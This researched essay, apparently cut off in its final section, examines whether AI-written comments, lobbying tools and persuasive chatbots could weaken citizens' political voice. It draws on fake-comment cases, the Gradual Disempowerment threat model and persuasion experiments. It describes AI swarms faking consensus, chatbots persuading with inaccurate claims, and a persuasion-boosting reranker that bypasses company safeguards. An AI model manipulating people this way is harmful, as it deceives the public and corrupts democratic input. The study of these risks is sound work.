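# Will AI-generated advocacy and content drown out citizens in democratic politics?

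## How could AI leave citizens with less political voice?

Political voice is what citizens say to officials and to each other to influence public decisions. It includes letters to legislators, comments on proposed regulations, petitions, protests and deliberation, meaning discussion in which people weigh reasons and one another's views before a decision. Officials can learn from a letter what they can't learn from an election result, such as which rule is hurting whom. Citizens hope for uptake, the effect that their input has on the decision itself. Until recently, nearly all of these activities took somebody's time. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise and hold a conversation, now produce a competent letter in seconds for almost nothing.

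People who worry that AI will weaken citizens' political voice make two claims, which public debate often treats as one. The first is that machine-written text could pile up until officials can no longer find, or no longer trust, what citizens send them. The second is that a government that gets its money, labour and security from AI systems could stop needing its citizens, and would then have little reason to listen however clearly they spoke. These claims call for different evidence and different remedies. Filtering out every fake letter would help officials find the real ones, but it would not give them a reason to read them. The first problem can also arise without the second, because a government that badly needs its voters can still lose track of what they want.

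### What a letter tells an official

A legislator who gets a letter about a school-funding bill learns both what it says and that someone took the time to write it. Economists call this kind of message a costly signal, meaning that the receiver learns something from the effort it took to send.

A toy example shows how much the effort of writing matters. Suppose that strength of feeling about the bill is spread evenly through the population from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (desperate), and that people write whenever their feeling exceeds the effort of writing. If the effort is 0.6, 40% of people write, and their average strength of feeling is 0.8. The legislator would have guessed 0.5 for a random constituent, so a letter raises that guess by 0.3. If an LLM cuts the effort to 0.05, 95% of people write, and their average is 0.525. A letter then raises the guess by only 0.025, so the legislator learns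 almost nothing from it about how strongly the writer feels.

The letters still show which side each writer is on, so together they have become something like an opinion poll. But a poll only works if each person counts once, and an LLM lets one sender write as thousands of people. Astroturfing, an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, is much older than AI, but it used to need paid staff or a template whose repeated wording exposed the campaign. An influence operation, a coordinated attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it, can deceive voters in the same way by posing as many ordinary people.

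So far the example makes the old system look better than it was, because it assumes that writing takes everyone the same effort. Suppose instead that half the population writes easily, at an effort of 0.2, while the other half works nights or struggles with official English and faces an effort of 0.9. Then 80% of the first group write and only 10% of the second, so eight letters in nine come from the people who find writing easy. Who writes now depends on free time and schooling as well as conviction, so somebody in the second group who cares at 0.85 stays silent while somebody in the first who cares at 0.25 gets heard.

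When writing takes less effort, people who had been silent start to write. If AI lowers everyone's effort to 0.05, each group sends half the letters, but the average strength of feeling behind them drops from about 0.64 to 0.525. If AI helps only the people who were struggling to write, lowering their effort to 0.2, each group still sends half the letters and the average is 0.6. The legislator then loses very little information and hears from twice as wide a public. Whether easier writing is a loss therefore depends a good deal on whose effort falls.

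Under notice and comment, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. A comment's value lies mostly in its content, such as a cost that staff overlooked or a legal flaw in the draft, because the agency isn't holding a vote. It therefore matters less to regulators than to legislators if comments become a weak signal of public feeling. The danger is that staff miss the one comment from a rural clinic that would have changed the rule. Agencies already sort through mass comment campaigns, which are organised to produce many similar comments on one proposal, often from real people using a template. Identical comments are easier to group than ten thousand differently worded ones, though real floods of comments may not yet have caused staff to miss important ones.

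### Whom to press and which clause to change

AI may offer campaigners more sophisticated tools than mass-produced messages. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, made that case in early 2023 in two essays on the blog Schneier on Security. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, they described automated comments as an old tactic that relies on numbers and saw a greater danger in lobbying, where success depends on knowing whom to press. An AI system that mapped the ties among legislators, donors and interest groups could identify the undecided members of the committee that holds a bill, then focus on the majority party as the bill nears a floor vote. It could look for a member who has influence with the leadership but too low a profile to attract much attention from other lobbyists. Human lobbyists already do this, but their expertise is expensive because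 it takes decades to build. Software could do it quickly, and in many legislatures at once.

The other essay, *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, is about choosing which clause to change. It starts from the work of the political scientist Amy McKay, who coined "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. McKay studied the 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments directly became amendments, and that a group's donations to particular senators on the committee raised its amendments' chances of passing.

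Schneier and Sanders argued that if a computer model can predict an amendment's fate, a machine can also search for amendments that will succeed. In the system they imagined, a language model trained on past amendments drafts a huge number of small changes and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one does. An economic model then works out how much each change would earn the client. Finally, a model of the political network identifies how to get the most profitable change into law.

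Nothing in this scheme needs a single fake citizen. Citizens lose their say because they never learn that there was anything to write about.

Schneier and Sanders expected the benefits to go mostly to people who already have influence, since software can identify the right recipient for a donation but can't supply the money or lobby in person at the Capitol. They proposed old remedies: fewer must-pass omnibus bills, where an unrelated provision can go unnoticed, more time between an amendment and the vote, and prompt disclosure of what lobbyists asked for. The McKay evidence covers one bill in one committee, and the complete system was hypothetical when they described it. It's a plausible way to gain influence, but nobody had measured how much influence it would give.

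Legislators can also use AI to draft laws. Porto Alegre in Brazil passed the first known AI-written law in 2023. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, see a possible benefit for legislators with small staffs, who often rely on model bills from lobbyists and advocacy groups. An AI draft may be less tied to those groups' interests. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* adds that legislators who can write more detailed statutes will leave less for the executive branch to decide. That could give citizens fewer chances to weigh in, because questions settled by statute don't go through notice and comment.

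Their 2025 book, also called *Rewiring Democracy*, is more balanced than the early essays. In a summary of it, *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), Schneier and Sanders argue that AI can work for or against the public interest, depending on how democracies integrate it now. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), they present an idea from one chapter, a digital proxy that learns a person's views, follows every ballot issue and votes on that person's behalf. They think this could make government more representative, but warn that people who hand over their political judgment may lose the habit of using it.

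### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Every scenario so far assumes that officials want to hear from the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. Its hypothesis is that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system or person plans a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens because of both explicit and implicit controls. The explicit controls include elections and public consultations. The implicit ones exist because states need people. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse orders, officials use some discretion in applying the law, and most citizens obey it without being forced. The paper draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states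 toward more inclusive institutions. States that needed educated workers had a reason to build schools, and those that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit controls matter more than the explicit ones, and that people underrate them because nobody has ever seen a state without them.

Citizens could lose political voice if AI took over the work that governments now depend on them to do. About 60% of US GDP now pays for labour. If most of that went to the owners of AI systems instead, governments would rely on taxing AI profits and would have less to gain from a healthy, educated, contented population. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers who might refuse orders. AI would draft and interpret laws, perhaps in a form that people couldn't follow without AI help. Each step would look sensible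 to the government taking it, because the machines would be cheaper and faster, and rival states would be doing the same.

Elections could continue even as citizens lose political voice. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, crime falls and services improve, while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. Consultations and protests lose influence because the state no longer depends on citizens' cooperation and can predict unrest. Civil liberties also become easier to roll back. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

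*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when people lose influence in one part of society, the loss can spread to others, and attempts to fix it tend to move the problem elsewhere. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping opinion, so people's economic losses also weaken their political and cultural influence. AI-made culture in turn shapes what voters ask for. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households get by, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on its payments, which gives it leverage over them. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to the effects of that culture on their opinions.

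This argument is conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that researchers could track, including the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in making policy, but they report no values for them. An earlier essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, raised a similar worry, that automation could undo the economic conditions that let democracy spread. It drew on the theory that industrialisation helped democracy by making it less frightening to elites, whose wealth was no longer in land that the poor wanted to divide up.

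### Votes, owners and resistance

One objection is that people don't have to be economically useful to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to give AI agents company-like entities of their own, responds to the worry about disempowerment in roughly this way, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners provide a partial test, since an article in The Political Quarterly describes older British voters as a group that can defend its interests on single issues. The prospect of a property wealth tax to pay for social care contributed to Theresa May's loss of a parliamentary majority in 2017. Those who had retired didn't need jobs to make their votes count, but they were voting in a state that depended on other people's wages, so their example is weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

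Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises a different doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Davidson can't see how heads of state and AI company chiefs would end up powerless unless the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals other than those of the people in charge of it. If that problem is solved, he guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

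Davidson seriously disagrees with the paper's forecast for humanity, but nearly concedes its point about citizens' political voice. Davidson accepts that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labour has no economic value, and describes the result as a route to power for a small number of owners, executives and officials. Everyone else would have about as little political voice as the paper predicts.

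In the discussion below the post, Kulveit answered that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so a population that lives on dividends or transfers depends entirely on the state's goodwill. Davidson replied that the same is true today. That is partly right, but a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while a person with only transfers can't. Kulveit also asked why formal power should continue to bring real power, and gave the British monarchy as a counterexample, since much is still done in the King's name but he decides little of it. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, and that one was executed and another deposed. If voters lost their power in a similar way, there might be a very visible fight first.

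Davidson expects something like that fight, or at least a response, because gradual problems give people time to understand them and citizens could have their own AI systems to represent their political interests. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar point from sociology. He argues that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse and none counteracts the decline, as though a whole society would succumb without organising against it. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they think corporate money would work against it and AI-assisted policing could stop unrest early. Neither side has evidence about whether resistance would be stronger than the forces against it. Jedlička seems right that the forecast should include counteracting forces, but including them makes the outcome less certain and doesn't show that citizens would win.

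### The evidence from oil

Rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people, are the nearest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their real-world example. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) summarizes the supposed rule as "no taxation, no representation." If oil revenue makes rulers less answerable to their citizens, AI revenue might do the same.

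Political scientists have disagreed for years about whether oil wealth harms democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had earlier followed each country over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. They used this method because oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many lasting ways unrelated to oil, which distort simple comparisons between them. The version published in 2011 made the weakness of earlier comparisons central to its argument.

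In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, which covered 1800 to 2006. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Their explanation is that governments in developing countries only began to capture the oil money in the 1970s, when they nationalised the industry. Lall later reran the analysis with a different method for filling gaps in the data and agreed with Andersen and Ross, though the post-1980 result still has critics.

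In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

The pattern has large exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark pump oil and remain stable democracies, and the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the AI argument needs. Since about 1980, oil money seems to have helped already unaccountable rulers stay that way, but there is much less sign that it has taken political voice away from people in established democracies.

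Andersen and Ross found that oil did its damage once governments held the money themselves. If AI profits stay with a few private companies, however, a state that lives on taxing them will depend on those companies, which is a different problem from depending on nobody. The oil analogy also understates the danger in one way, because even the richest oil monarchy needs human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a state that can do without them, but no such state has ever existed to study.

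## Are AI-written comments and letters drowning out real citizens?

Officials have already received millions of fake and mass-produced comments, but the largest known case came before LLMs, and nobody has firmly linked the recent cases to LLMs. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* puts the total at 21.7 million comments. An astroturf campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of these, and a college student who supported net neutrality sent another 7 million with an automated script.

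The fake comments were easy to spot because they reused the same text. Only 6% of the comments the FCC received were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. An LLM can vary the wording of each comment, which removes that clue.

### Would a legislator notice?

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University, who wrote the Brookings article, tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3 generated new letters using these as examples. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies. They reasoned that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that looked robotic.

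Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. The reply rates were nearly identical on guns and health care. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though that could be chance, and about 4 points worse on the other three issues. Some of its letters had obvious flaws, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

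So an AI-written letter could already pass for a constituent's in 2020. The experiment doesn't show that these letters changed votes, since an office can reply politely while the legislator votes as planned. It also didn't test whether AI letters drown out real ones, because each legislator got only four or five emails and Kreps and Kriner didn't measure whether real constituents got fewer replies.

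They suggested that offices could use detection software, which researchers had found to be close to 90% accurate. But software that accurate can still flag more human letters than machine-written ones. Suppose an office gets 10,000 letters, an LLM wrote 500 of them, and the software classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 450 machine-written letters and 950 human ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged letters come from people who wrote their own. Some of the 450 may also come from real constituents who asked a chatbot to help with their English.

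### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments.

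A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, and he didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

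Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff found some strange messages. Several came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people had sent the message and three knew nothing about it.

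Three of the five replies indicated a false name, but the other 167 people never answered, so the share of false names among the 172 could be anything from under 2% to almost 99%. The district itself said it couldn't draw a conclusion.

It's also unclear what role AI played. The republished article's headline refers to AI-generated comments, but its text says that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers them to clients for personalising messages. He had earlier described contacting more than half a million people from the firm's database. If that's right, about one in 25 would have had to agree to send a message, which isn't absurd for a well-organised campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, doubts his denial. Advocates asked California's attorney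 general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

No one has shown that the emails decided the vote, either. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink boasted that they had. But the rules had many other opponents, including almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost. Still, one changed vote would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered.

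Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to constituents who had apparently emailed them through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and were told that those people had sent nothing. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names through another platform, Speak4. If these denials are true, somebody misused people's names, which is a serious abuse but doesn't require AI.

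### A hundred thousand names against a tax

Washington State had a similar dispute in February 2026, over a bill to tax personal income above $1 million at 9.9%. The legislature lets anyone sign in online as "pro" or "con" before a hearing. By the day before the House hearing, KUOW reported, there were more than 100,000 sign-ins against the bill and fewer than 10,000 others.

The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that the names signed in against the tax bill included that of Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored it. The list also named a former Democratic congressman and a union official, whose name was entered at 4:32 a.m. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins and counted over 22,000 duplicates for the House hearing.

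In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, Wilson (2026) described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence doesn't establish that. A sign-in contains only a name, contact details and a position, so someone faking them needs a list of names more than a language model. The form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and Invest in Washington Now suspected automation because many duplicates arrived within seconds of each other. But some companies charge $1 to $3 per thousand forms to have people solve these puzzles by hand, according to Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026).

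That blog post also analysed all 123,289 sign-in records available the day before the House hearing and found oddities on both sides. About 2,800 names on the "con" side appeared only overnight. On the "pro" side, 934 sign-ins arrived in a few hours before dawn on 20 February, with no repeated names. Without the suspicious overnight names, about 90,400 people remained against the bill and 9,100 for it.

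The method has weaknesses. A real supporter who signs in once at 2 a.m. has no reason to sign in again during the day, and someone who submits fake sign-ins during office hours would pass every test. But the duplicates that the tax's supporters reported can't explain the margin, because opponents would still lead by nearly eight to one if all 22,000 were removed from the "con" side.

In November 2026, Washington voters rejected Initiative 645, which would have repealed the tax. On election night, 58.1% had voted to keep the tax, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). The initiative's backers soon conceded, according to Bramwell's *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (2026). Opponents of the tax made up about 91% of the sign-ins that passed the blog's checks but only about 42% of the early vote.

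This gap shows how far a count of sign-ins, even honest ones, can be from public opinion. It doesn't prove that the sign-ins were fake. People who hated the tax may have been keener to sign in, and in the campaign before the vote, the tax's defenders raised more than three times as much money as the repeal campaign.

The House chief clerk opened an inquiry, and legislators alerted the attorney general. Neither office appears to have published findings by early December 2026. Suspicion fell on everyone who had taken part. April Berg, who chairs the House Finance Committee, said in Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* that the manipulation had "called into question every sign in on this bill." Real opponents of the tax lost some influence, because legislators who disliked their message now had a respectable reason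 to discount it. People might also stop writing if they expect officials to take them for bots, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Ten years of federal comments

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on public comments, with a dataset of 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The team used LLMs to extract the claims in the comments and match them to individual provisions of each rule and to the agency's replies. About 30% of the comments showed specialised knowledge, for example by citing a statute. Even among comments from private individuals, nearly one in ten was technical.

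Agencies also took wording directly from comments into their final rules. They did this with 11% of the comments that the team matched to a provision the agency had revised, and 26% of those matched to a provision it had added. Human reviewers checked a sample of these cases and confirmed 80% of the sample.

These percentages describe comments matched to provisions that changed, a small and favourable group. Across the whole dataset, the team could link only about 18% of comments to any agency reply. The total of 42.3 million comments is also misleading, because roughly 25 million of them belong to the 2017 net neutrality docket. The team grouped near-identical comments before analysing them, so the 30% is best read as a share of distinct comments, not of all comments submitted.

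DOCKET is good evidence that public comments have influenced federal rules, but weak evidence on whether AI is now drowning them out. Spangher and colleagues didn't test whether AI had written any of the comments, and their method would have trouble detecting an AI campaign. It groups comments by shared wording, so 10,000 versions of one argument, each worded differently by an LLM, could look like 10,000 separate contributions. Most of the ten years studied also came before ChatGPT, and an average over the whole period could hide a recent drop in agencies' attention to comments.

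### Whose views go missing when AI does the writing?

Spangher and colleagues also used the dataset to compare LLM-written comments with those people had submitted. They gave five models 558 real proposals and asked how each rule should change. The models imitated the style of public comments well, but with the basic prompt only 18% to 30% of their claims matched one that a human commenter had made. The kinds of argument differed sharply, as shown by the results for GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

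| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| make a moral or value argument | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| draw on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| ask for a change to the proposal, not an addition or deletion | 43.8% | 85.9% |

About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's claims. Citizens who use a model to write for them may therefore send a milder letter than they meant to, and it may leave out their own story.

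Most of the models agreed with labour unions less often than with any other group. When Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, addressed the same point as a union, it agreed with the union only 26% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with unions 61% of the time, compared with 68% for industry, the group it agreed with most. Other human commenters also tend to disagree with unions, so the low agreement partly reflects how unpopular the unions' positions are. But the models also said little about safety, which was the subject of three-quarters of the unions' claims and only 6% of the models' claims.

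Telling a model to write as a union representative didn't help much. It changed the side the model took more than the arguments it could make. Giving GPT-5 access to facts from real comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of its claims that matched a human one from 18% to 25%.

This suggests that the loss depends on how people use chatbots. The test gave the models a proposed rule but no input from a citizen. A warehouse worker who describes an accident on the loading dock supplies what the models lacked, and the chatbot can turn her account into a clear comment. Someone who types "write a comment against this rule" and sends the result adds little that the agency couldn't have generated itself. The newest model in the test, GPT-5, was also more than a year old when the paper appeared, so current models may do better.

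### Arguments count, but do numbers?

Federal agencies have some protection against floods of comments because notice-and-comment law doesn't treat comments as votes. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, but repeating a weak argument a million times doesn't make it significant.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seems to handle comments roughly as the law intends, without counting them as votes. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split the agency's proposed rules into single requirements, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and checked which ones changed. The agency revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance. If comments worked like votes, the agency should have revised the opposed requirements more often. Most revisions were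 to requirements that no commenter had mentioned. The comments date from 2010 to 2022, so they show how the agency handled form letters and ordinary campaigns, not comments written by LLMs.

Neither the California air district nor the Washington legislature has to follow this federal law. Their members can treat a full inbox as a sign of what the public wants, so they are a better target for anyone who can fill it. Federal agencies can also filter out template campaigns, according to earlier research that Spangher and colleagues cite, though they warn that comments that imitate human style more closely could get past the filters.

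Remedies depend on what is wrong with a comment. Steven Balla and colleagues, in a 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguished mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments filed under someone else's name. Ten thousand people who knowingly send the same template have done nothing wrong, and a machine-written comment may still point out a real flaw in a rule. But using a stranger's name is fraud, whoever wrote the text. In May 2024 the US House passed a bill on computer-generated and mass comments, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, by voice vote, but it didn't become law. Since 2019 California has required automated accounts to disclose that they're automated when they try to influence people about politics. That law doesn't mention AI and may not cover an email sent in a real person's name.

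Identity checks would deal most directly with stolen names. The Washington form asked for a name and address but apparently verified neither. The California air district is considering a secure portal for comments, and the Washington House clerk is planning changes to the sign-in system. A simple check would email each sender a link to confirm the comment. With that, the California district could have asked all 20,000 people at the time, instead of writing to 172 of them afterwards and hearing from five. But fakers can set up their own email accounts, so stopping a determined campaign would take a stronger check, such as a government ID.

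Stronger identity checks also keep out some of the people officials most need to hear from. An employee who reports that her company breaks a safety rule may not want her name on a public docket, and an immigrant may not want to give a government office his address. People without the right documents or the patience for online forms will drop out too. An agency that wants facts and arguments has little reason to exclude these people, since an anonymous comment about a faulty valve is just as useful if it's true. A legislature that publishes totals for and against a bill has much more reason to check identities, though it could stop publishing the totals instead.

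Agencies are also using AI to cope with the volume, and at least seven federal agencies report that it helps them analyse comments. Spangher and colleagues worry that a tool with the biases they found would reduce a hundred thousand comments to procedural points that an average lawyer would raise and the agency already knows. They tested how models write comments, not how they summarise them, so this remains a guess. Agencies could easily check this by having staff read a random sample of the comments the software set aside and count how many deserved an answer.

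## Can AI sway the public on a scale that matters?

In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does, and can get them to sign a real petition. The likely effect on a whole country is much smaller, because few people choose to talk politics with a campaign's chatbot. Petitions and public consultations are easier to influence than elections, since a few thousand extra people can look like widespread public support.

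### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, that AI lets anyone create fake people who pass for real online. He compared this to counterfeiting money, which societies punish severely because it destroys the trust that trade depends on. He wanted AI companies to mark their systems' output so that people could recognise it.

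In The Economist that year, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that democracy is a conversation and a machine that masters language can hack it. He argued that someone debating a bot can't persuade it, but it keeps learning how to persuade them. He added that it could also win a person's affection and use that to influence them.

The more recent warnings are about groups of fake people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

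A swarm would influence people mainly by creating a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is sensible if those others made up their own minds. But if one sender's accounts in a parents' group, a football forum and a gardening page all turn against the same bill, a reader may mistake them for dozens of people who reached that view independently. Swarms could also harass a journalist or an official until they withdrew from public life.

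Human-run campaigns have struggled to sway the public on a large scale. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such campaigns. They say most of the harms may happen under certain conditions, and they have no measurements of a swarm of AI accounts changing an election.

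### What nine minutes with a chatbot can do

Researchers have measured a simpler effect, how far one chatbot can move one person's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some took part more than once, so the paper's count of participants is 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

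The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message from a similar model moved them by only 6 or 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but its experiments were smaller. A month after the conversation, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

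Bigger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models from Meta and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a capable persuader without going through a large company's safeguards.

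Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies, producing a 10.6-point effect, compared with 8.3 points when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than giving the model no strategy. Tailoring the argument to personal details added less than half a point, which should calm some fears about microtargeting.

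Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that chatbots run out of true facts when pushed to supply more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). This version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and hardly anyone could check that many as they went along.

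Rand, Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on voters before three elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposition voters were much larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points. Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

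### Is AI better at this than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early studies and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. One of the seven, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbots with videos of people making a political case, including real campaign advertisements.

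Newer models have been more persuasive than conventional political messages in experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Four of the models raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a human advocate's short video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement, though the advertisement's figure comes from the team's earlier experiment.

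The chatbots had more time to make their case than the videos did. They typically wrote more than 600 words, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds. The team didn't test a human who talked with each voter for as long as the chatbots did. Chen and his co-authors also found that the instruction to use facts made Anthropic's Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.

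Telling people that they're talking to an AI may not protect them from its arguments. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were equally persuasive whether they claimed to be human or admitted to being AI. Dennett's proposal to mark AI output would help more against swarms, because a false crowd works only if readers think its members are people. A thousand posts marked as machine-written would lose most of their force. But none of these experiments tested a swarm, so they can't show whether a thousand fake neighbours would persuade people more than one well-informed chatbot that admits to being AI.

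### From opinions to signatures

People can change their minds without doing anything about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore asked people to sign real British petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, proportional representation and the protection of trees. To be counted as signing, a person had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

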